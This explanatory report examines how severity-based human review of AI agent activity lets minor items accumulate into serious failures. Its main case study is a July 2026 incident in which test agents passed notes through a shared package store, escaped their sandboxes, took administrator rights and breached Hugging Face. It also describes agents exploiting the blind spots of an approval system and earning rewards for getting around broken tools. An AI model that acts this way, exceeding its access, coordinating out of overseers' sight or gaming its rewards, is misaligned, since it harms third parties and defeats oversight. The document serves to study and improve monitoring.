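# How individually minor AI risks below review thresholds accumulate into serious failures

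## How severity-based review of AI activity works

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. The sequence of actions and results on one task is an agent run, which research papers often call a trajectory, and the written record of a run is its transcript. A run can end after a few steps or last for days.

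Agents produce far more text than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time at Anthropic. The report also estimates that one person reading full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what about 10,000 OpenAI agents wrote while working for 88 hours on a famous mathematics problem.

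Companies therefore have software read the activity first. A monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that reads an agent's activity and scores it. A severity gate is a rule that sends an item to human review only if its score reaches a set threshold. An action, alert or incident that scores lower is a below-threshold item, and it normally goes into a log that nobody opens unless something else goes wrong. Supporters point out that reviewers tire and should focus on the worst items. Critics answer that minor items can accumulate, combine or escalate into a serious failure.

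### From an action to a reviewer or a log

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such system. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to get a job running on a shared computing cluster, and the agent might delete a large batch of other jobs in the process. Some of Anthropic's tools can block an action before it happens, but the main monitoring works after the fact, so the command runs immediately. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6 at the time, then reads the exchange and either flags it or passes it. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which discards common kinds of false alarm. For one of the two monitors in use, this stage discarded 95% of the flags. Another tool summarises the rest and shows the most worrying actions to researchers, who read about 50 runs a week. If they find something strange, staff decide how much effort to spend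 on it, and they are less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident.

In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs en masse. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic says this is probably because the second stage favours activity on the high-risk pathways that most concern the company. Anthropic would have liked the pipeline to surface the deletions too, since they plainly went against what the user wanted.

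An item that does get through can reach a person quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began to look at it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Activity can also escape review because no monitor ever scores it. In April, Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline left out most evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, an incident from that month went undetected for roughly three months, until staff began reviewing existing evaluation transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company has extended the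 monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models.

### What a score measures

A monitor's severity score may represent the harm an event did, the harm it could have done, or the monitor's confidence that something is wrong. The deleted jobs show how much these can differ. Suppose the owners restart everything the same afternoon. The harm done is a few lost hours, perhaps 2 on a scale of 10. Suppose also that the agent had permission to delete a month-long computation with no saved copy, and missed it only because of the order in which it worked through the list. The potential harm is then more like an 8. The monitor's confidence is higher still, say 9, because the transcript contains the deletion command and no request for it. With a threshold of 5, a gate that uses potential harm or confidence sends the event to a person, while one that uses harm done only logs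 it.

Scoring potential harm also requires deciding which harms count. Anthropic's second stage concentrated on pathways to catastrophe, and by that standard an accidental deletion ranks low even when it is certain and damaging. If a score combines likelihood and severity, a middling number may mean a certain nuisance or an unlikely disaster, and a reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell which.

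### Missed cases and false alarms

No threshold perfectly separates harmful items from harmless ones. A missed case is a harmful item that never reaches review, and a false alarm is a harmless item that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items or runs that the monitor flags. Lowering a given monitor's threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

Changing the monitor can affect both how much dangerous behaviour it catches and how much ordinary activity it flags. When Anthropic replaced one of its monitors with a version that reasons in writing before giving a verdict, the catch rate on synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour rose from 92% to 100%, and the share of ordinary internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. On seven real transcripts that staff had picked out for reckless behaviour or security risk, the new version caught five and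 the old one six, a difference too small to mean much.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor can flag far more actions than people can review. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and its staff can review 0.01% of them. That is 1,000 reviews a day, which at five minutes each is full-time work for ten or eleven people. If 100 of the 10 million actions are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them, it also flags about 100,000 harmless actions. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is genuine, so reviewers who picked 1,000 flags at random would find about one harmful action on average.

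To reduce the flags to a number that people can read, the company has to raise the threshold or add a filter until only about one harmless action in 10,000 reaches reviewers. This will probably also remove some of the 90 genuine cases. The threshold then depends at least as much on the size of the review team as on any judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

### The unit of review

A monitor also needs a unit to score, which may be a single action, a whole run, everything that one user asks for, or the entire fleet of agents that a company operates. If an agent looks up an access key and opens a customer database while fixing a bug, a monitor that scores each action separately may well pass both, because neither is odd by itself. A reading of the full run could show that the key belonged to someone else and that the task never required the database. Even a review of full runs can miss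 a harmful project that one person spreads over twenty conversations, or an error of one cent per invoice that looks trivial until someone adds it up across the whole fleet.

OpenAI had incidents with a model that works for long periods without supervision. The model had learned the blind spots of an approval system and worked around them. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole runs, checking what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to as well as whether each action is permissible.

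*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides human oversight in general into real-time and systemic oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data collected over days or weeks, as when a designer sees a model's performance drift and eventually retrains it. Assessing fairness between groups requires systemic oversight because it involves comparing many decisions.

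Reviewing a whole run takes longer than reviewing a single action, the verdict may come after the damage is done, and one bad step is harder to spot among thousands of good ones. The number of items a percentage represents also depends on the unit. If a run averages 200 actions, 10 million actions make 50,000 runs, so 0.01% is 1,000 actions or five runs.

### A four-level scheme

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a worked-out design for severity-based review. It starts from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a system can fail, and adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard.

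| Level | What the failure does | Response in the design | Findings in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the integrity of the whole process | Automated processing halts and people step in immediately | 0 |
| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews before anyone relies on the output | 243 |
| L3, marginal | Degrades results that remain usable | People review periodic samples | 10,210 |
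| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Software handles or defers it | 0 |

The severity gate lies between L2 and L3. Boston and colleagues tried the design on an AI system that checks company accounts. They generated sets of financial documents for 120 fictional manufacturers and recorded 220 runs, 100 on documents with one planted error and 120 on clean documents. The monitors were simple rules and statistical tests, and each test had a fixed severity level, so nobody had to classify findings one by one. All the L2 findings went to people and all the L3 findings went to automated tracking. The trial did not test the design's sampling of L3 findings.

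The gate cut the human workload by a factor of 43, but most of the findings it sent to people were worthless. Of the 243 L2 findings, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden system files as documents that the AI system had failed to process. Below the gate, 10,057 of the 10,210 L3 findings came from a single test and reflected a single defect. One stage of the system treated every document as an invoice. A second defect left the cross-checking stage with nothing to compare, so the system could not detect the planted errors.

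Each of those ten thousand findings was marginal by itself, but the fault behind them had helped disable the audit. The same test fired about 46 times in every run, so anyone who looked across the runs would have noticed the pattern. Boston and colleagues deliberately chose a system with known defects, and they count the diagnosis as a success for the monitoring. But the routing rule used severity alone, so it would have sent the pattern to automated tracking. Their full method also weighs how likely a failure is and how widely it spreads, which requires data from real deployment. The trial was synthetic and involved one immature system, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere.

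### How much activity people review

In real use, people review a much smaller share than in that trial, where they received 2% of the findings. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from two companies' voluntary reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs were escalated for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged and between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total.

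These numbers cover Anthropic's most-used internal platform and OpenAI's internal coding agents. They count runs, so they are not directly comparable with a budget counted in actions. They also leave out ordinary supervision. Anthropic reports that its staff usually check agents' work and that people review code before it enters shared codebases. These checks are a real safeguard, but an engineer who reads finished code mostly sees the result of a run and may never look at the steps that led to it.

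There is little direct evidence about the transcripts that go unreviewed. Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that do not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses. Samples of this size can rule out common failures but not rare ones. A reader who finds nothing wrong in 1,000 random transcripts can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% are bad, and 0.3% of 50 million transcripts a week is 150,000.

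Anthropic later ran a far larger search, after it learned that models under test had reached real outside systems. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about, including one from January 2026 that an earlier, narrower scan had missed. That search targeted one kind of event, which leaves recognisable traces such as web addresses. A severity gate leaves many other kinds of event unreviewed, including small errors and minor departures from instructions, which stay in the log with low scores. Some of these may belong to failures that no single score would reveal.

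## The warning signs before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had asked them to do this. They had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and many of them went outside the assignment to look for ways to cheat. Warning signs had appeared since April, and OpenAI staff saw some of them.

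Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript they read dates from 7 July or later. The history of April, May and most of June therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

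| Date | Event | How OpenAI learned of it at the time | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to a shared software store | It did not, as far as it has reported | None |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there for other agents | It did not, as far as it has reported | None |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team saw related activity around this date | OpenAI reports none |
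| 27 June | Agents scan the research network | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under agent traffic | A monitoring system raised an alert | Responders rebuilt the store, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | It did not | None |
| 19 July | Agents misuse credentials inside OpenAI | A security tool raised an alert | Responders stopped the evaluation |

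### From a stray file to the open internet

OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can access. Many of the sandboxes gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. But agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to Artifactory, a package store that ran on OpenAI's own network and could reach the internet.

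The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI has found in the store dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach them through the store, failed, and left a file behind by accident. On 12 May another agent needed a database file that its sandbox lacked, and it wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Within a day other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own, and the store came to serve as a message board. The agents did not have to break in to post, because the shared login already allowed them to write files.

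A monitor that scored these items by harm done would have given all of them close to zero. Their potential harm was greater, but only a reader who knew how much OpenAI relied on keeping the agents apart could have seen that. An incident on 13 May also resembled the July breach on a smaller scale. An agent that did have permission to browse used a Hugging Face access token, left exposed on the web, to search for a missing file.

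By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the message board. Around then, an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access and saw an agent using the board. OpenAI reports no earlier case of a person noticing anything. The company has not said how serious the team thought the problem was or whom the team told.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

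On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which network connections are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a way to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

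OpenAI has not explained why. One guess is that staff took this alert as a normal part of the test, since a hacking test produces hacking alerts. That would be close to normalisation of deviance, safety researchers' term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule that have so far done no harm. The responders do not seem to have found the previous evening's administrator takeover, which was discovered only on 5 July.

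Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the store down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders treated it as serious. They found an unauthorised account with lasting access, took the store offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they told the software's developer about the flaw and switched to a rebuilt store, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders in charge did not know the board existed and did not understand what the communication between agents meant. They treated the incident as a compromised server, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

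Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest new run that METR examined. They had a new message board by that afternoon. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Once they could run commands there, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several of its computing clusters.

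Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its internal network, which agents were by then attacking too. The alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. It went public the next day.

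### Activity on the message board

METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week, so the great majority never used this board.

The board began with one agent asking for ideas about a problem it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, after one agent showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some agents declined to take part, and a few posted objections.

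The tasks help to explain which agents ended up on the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join. The failures therefore had a common cause, which was that many copies of one persistent model had tasks they could not finish and access to the same store.

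Reviewing transcripts one at a time can miss a problem like this, because an agent's request for a hint looks harmless on its own. Anyone who watched the store as a whole would be alarmed to see more than a thousand messages in three hours among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

These counts are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They caught those agents making errors and expect others remain. METR believes the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board.

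### What changed during training

After the breach, OpenAI used automated monitors to review millions of records of training and test runs. It published results for a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Over part of that run, agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more severe forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

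In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 runs contain an unauthorised message, both at the start of training and at the end. An agent passes data to another agent in one of those 20 runs at the start and in eight at the end. A chart that counts violations stays flat at 2%, while a monitor that scores severity well shows an eightfold rise. The evidence on this point favours scoring severity over counting minor events.

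An agent that looks for hidden files or tests the limits of a tool has usually done little harm, so a review that screens incidents by severity may let every such case through. People can see the rise in this probing only if they count cases over time. The rise had an identifiable source. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned a reward for getting around broken tools in this way, and training can make rewarded behavior more common.

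OpenAI had a large advantage in drawing these curves because it knew what to look for. For the review, it improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases the monitor finds) on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the breach. The monitor as it was in May might have missed much of this behaviour. OpenAI also chose this training run because it helped produce the model behind the attack. It offers no matching curves from a run that ended without an incident, and similar trends may be common in such runs.

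### Missing monitors, a lenient judgement and divided knowledge

The best documented failure is that OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the evaluations in this incident. It already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for many training runs of its leading models and a significant majority of internal coding work. Because nothing scored the agents' reasoning in July, a badly placed threshold cannot explain why no one saw their reasoning.

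Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about this kind of gap, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times. The story's opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), describes their concern as a lack of appropriate monitoring of the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security protocols followed.

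The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure. A tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated learned that the agents had a message board and were moving through the network, but they decided the run could continue. A lower review threshold would have changed nothing, because the alert had already reached human review. The late-May observation may also belong in this category, but OpenAI has not disclosed how the internal team rated it.

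OpenAI also never combined what its teams knew separately. By 5 July one team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access. On-call staff had traced a network scan to the same board. Incident responders had found that someone or something held administrator rights over the store. Viewed separately, these findings could pass for a curiosity in a training run, a noisy hacking test and a hacked server, but together they describe agents that coordinate across separate runs, get onto the internet and take over internal systems.

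The way OpenAI categorised incidents probably made this worse. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. On 5 July, responders quickly closed the security hole they had found, but they did not examine the agents' behaviour, and it recurred when the tests resumed.

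OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its shorter post uses "should" instead of "could".

### Whether current monitoring would have prevented the breach

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The first internal data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have gone out by early 10 July.

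If that is right, it strongly supports the diagnosis that monitors were missing, because OpenAI would only have needed to extend a tool it already had, without a new method for adding up small risks. Another test also supports this diagnosis. OpenAI ran the automated reviewer from its coding product on several of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Many of the agents' actions in July were evidently serious enough to score highly on their own.

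The claim is hard to check, however. OpenAI tuned its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, at least for the retrospective review, and has not said how much of that tuning the deployed system shares. It also does not give a false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff fifty times a day would also have paged them before this breach, but by July they might have been ignoring its alerts.

The statement is a much weaker answer to the problem of judgement. On 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. Staff paged on 10 July could have done the same under the practices of the time. They would have had enough time to act, since responders on 19 July took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Whether the page would have prevented anything depends on what OpenAI expected its responders to do with it.

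The statement barely addresses divided knowledge. It concerns a warning in July, six weeks after an internal team had seen the board and the internet access. If the same monitor had covered the training runs in May, it might have paged someone then, but OpenAI does not claim so. Paging both security and research staff makes it more likely that somebody recognises the pattern, but they still receive only one alert and have to remember or look up last month's.

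### The new triggers and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's changes address all three problems, some more fully than others. On coverage, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the breach. For models of the more capable Astra class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

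For judgement, the company is developing severity-based escalation triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The triggers depend on the type of conduct, whether or not it has caused harm. Under a strict reading, the note of 12 May would have qualified as unauthorised coordination, although it was only a request for a file.

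The monitors feed an alert system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

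The pause rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run, whereas on 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Staff would find it difficult to dismiss an alert like the one about the port sweep as a false positive, because the responders' investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. They could still argue that such activity was harmless in a hacking test, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on how they interpret "false positive".

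The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a person or system must still assign the severity. A stray file or a polite note would probably be rated lower, and OpenAI has published little about how it handles lower-rated alerts. The company is also specifying which teams must take part in responding to misaligned behaviour and who may pause a run or approve a restart. That should help when knowledge is divided between teams. As OpenAI describes them, neither the triggers nor the pause rule includes a regular comparison of minor items across weeks and teams.

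### Limits of a single case

People who search backwards from a disaster nearly always find earlier signs of it, and there is no obvious point at which to stop looking. OpenAI staff traced the breach to 7 May when they spoke at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Three weeks after the talk, the company's timeline started earlier, on 20 April. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the late-May observation among several missed chances. They may be right, but staff would have had to pick it out from everything else that looked odd that month.

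Nobody has published how many alerts like the one on 27 June OpenAI's research network produces, so it is hard to judge whether letting the run continue was reasonable. That decision looks careless if there are only five such alerts a year, but if there are 2,000 and one of them precedes a breach, a policy of stopping the run each time would mean 1,999 unnecessary stops.

Other incidents show that this behaviour recurs. OpenAI has notified dozens of other organisations after reviewing its models' past activity online, and the Hugging Face breach remains the most severe case it has found, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). METR had documented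 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But these lists include only cases in which something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a minor event is to lead to a major one.

It is also unclear whether the early events caused the breach. The rebuild of 6 July erased the old messages and closed the route to administrator rights, and the agents then used a different flaw to get out. But the underlying conditions remained: impossible tasks, a shared store, and a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. The events of May and June are therefore better described as precursors that share causes with the breach than as stages that added up to it. For the same reason, it is doubtful that stopping the run on 27 June would have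 prevented the breach. OpenAI did interrupt its cyber evaluations in early July, and the agents had a new message board about a day after the restart.

More evidence may emerge about why staff decided as they did. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. European law may produce less evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

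## The case for sending only severe items to human review

Defenders of the severity gate expect that lowering the threshold after a breach like the one in July would backfire. Reviewers would read more of what agents do, but their hours are fixed and almost everything an agent does is harmless, so time spent on harmless items would leave less for harmful ones.

People who face too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 cases approval was automatic. Some users had switched to a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again"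 for shell commands. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

Kale and colleagues ran a more direct test, reported in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). They compared blanket oversight of agents with a scheme in which monitors selected cases for people to judge. At a 1% false alarm rate, the selective scheme raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15%. The agents were misbehaving covertly in a test environment, and the gain may differ at other false alarm rates.

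### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) turns the argument into a model. A monitor gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the rest wait for a person. Letting through an action that should have been blocked carries a penalty of 50 points, while sending the reviewer a safe one carries a penalty of 1. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the policy with the lowest penalty on Turan's test set is to escalate almost everything.

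The model then lets the reviewer tire. The chance that the reviewer judges an item correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of items the reviewer has received so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 items, 60% reliable at the 45th, and only 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can now get through because the monitor passed it or because a tired person approved it. As the monitor escalates more, the first kind of miss becomes rarer and the second more common, so safety rises at first and then falls.

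| Reviewer's capacity (items) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones. The more routine actions the monitor escalates, the sooner the reviewer becomes tired enough to approve the malicious one.

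These results come from a simulation. As Turan acknowledges, the rise and fall follows directly from the assumption that reviewers perform worse as their workload grows. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers.

The table also supports current practice less than the headline suggests. The safest policy still sends about two thirds of actions to a person, whereas companies appear to review less than 0.01% of agent activity. This gap is partly because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by design. The safest share would be far lower in ordinary traffic, but the model does not show how low. Extra review capacity also helps more than a better threshold. Moving from full escalation to the safest share cuts the danger let through by 13 to 17 percentage points, while raising capacity from 10 to 50 items cuts it by 30 or more. A company that accepts the model therefore has at least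 as strong a reason to hire reviewers as to raise its threshold.

The test set consists of 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 safe, 52 that need approval and 31 that the monitor should block. To see how far such labels are a matter of opinion, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is the agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most there could be:

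kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if pairs of raters agreed on 71% of actions and chance would give 40%, kappa would be 0.31/0.60, or about 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so at least 42 actions would go to human review under the cautious standard but not the pragmatic one. Three roles played by a language model are a poor substitute for three people, but the result suggests that a severity threshold may be less objective than it looks.

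### Evidence from real reviewers

The largest study of people reviewing agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

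That decline fits Turan's curve, but in his model a fresh reviewer catches everything, and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Most of the misses must have had some cause other than a long session. The testers were working on projects that were not their own, which gave them little reason to be careful. They were also in the middle of a task, unlike the dedicated staff who read flagged transcripts. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

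Better review takes longer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log took a median of 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. This exploratory result favours sending only severe items to human review, because a company with a fixed staff has to cut the number of decisions if each good one takes more than twice as long.

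However, fewer prompts do not automatically make people more discerning. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed all 18. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that overreached. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach and the second 53.9%, so there is no sign that the shorter queue improved people's judgement. Yan did not test that difference, and the decisions took only about two minutes in total, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a $12 travel insurance policy that a user might welcome.

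Medicine has a longer record, because hospital software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Yet clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less responsive, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. The paper also cites an earlier review of several studies that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

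If clutter and repetition do more damage than workload, raising the severity threshold may not be the best remedy. In the accounting trial by Boston and colleagues, one test produced more than ten thousand marginal findings that reflected a single defect. Software could have merged them into one item for a person to review, which would have required almost no attention.

### The low-stakes argument

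Reviewers can safely ignore minor items if someone can correct the resulting errors later. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out when this holds in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He was trying to isolate a research problem, not defend a review scheme, but his conditions fit this debate well.

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it before the errors add up to much.

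The formal version uses three quantities. The most that any one decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, is ρ. The delay before training can take account of a decision, counted in decisions, is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple learning problems with convex loss functions. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

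The argument depends on reversibility. The product ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it, has to be small compared with everything at stake. An agent that deletes the only copy of a dataset or publishes a secret key can break this condition with one action, and so can a system able to corrupt its own training. Slow detection also breaks it by making k large. At 50 million runs a week, the low estimate for Anthropic's main internal platform, a fault that goes unnoticed for three months could recur in any of about 650 million runs.

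It also depends on detecting mistakes, since training can correct only what its feedback marks as wrong. Christiano concedes that even if every decision is low-stakes, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". OpenAI's agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around broken tools, a small example of feedback that encouraged the wrong behavior.

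A severity gate can weaken the argument that seems to justify it, because if low-scored items go into a log that nobody opens, nobody learns which of them were errors, however easy each one is to fix. Defenders of the gate need another source of feedback, such as automated grading of everything or random checks of unreviewed items, and graders who would recognise a minor error as an error.

### Scoring the harm that could have happened

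To address the worry that minor items accumulate, defenders would keep the severity threshold but score each event by the harm it could have done, so that a near miss counts as severe. They would also send some kinds of event to human review whatever their score, such as an agent's attempt to disable its own logging, even if the attempt fails.

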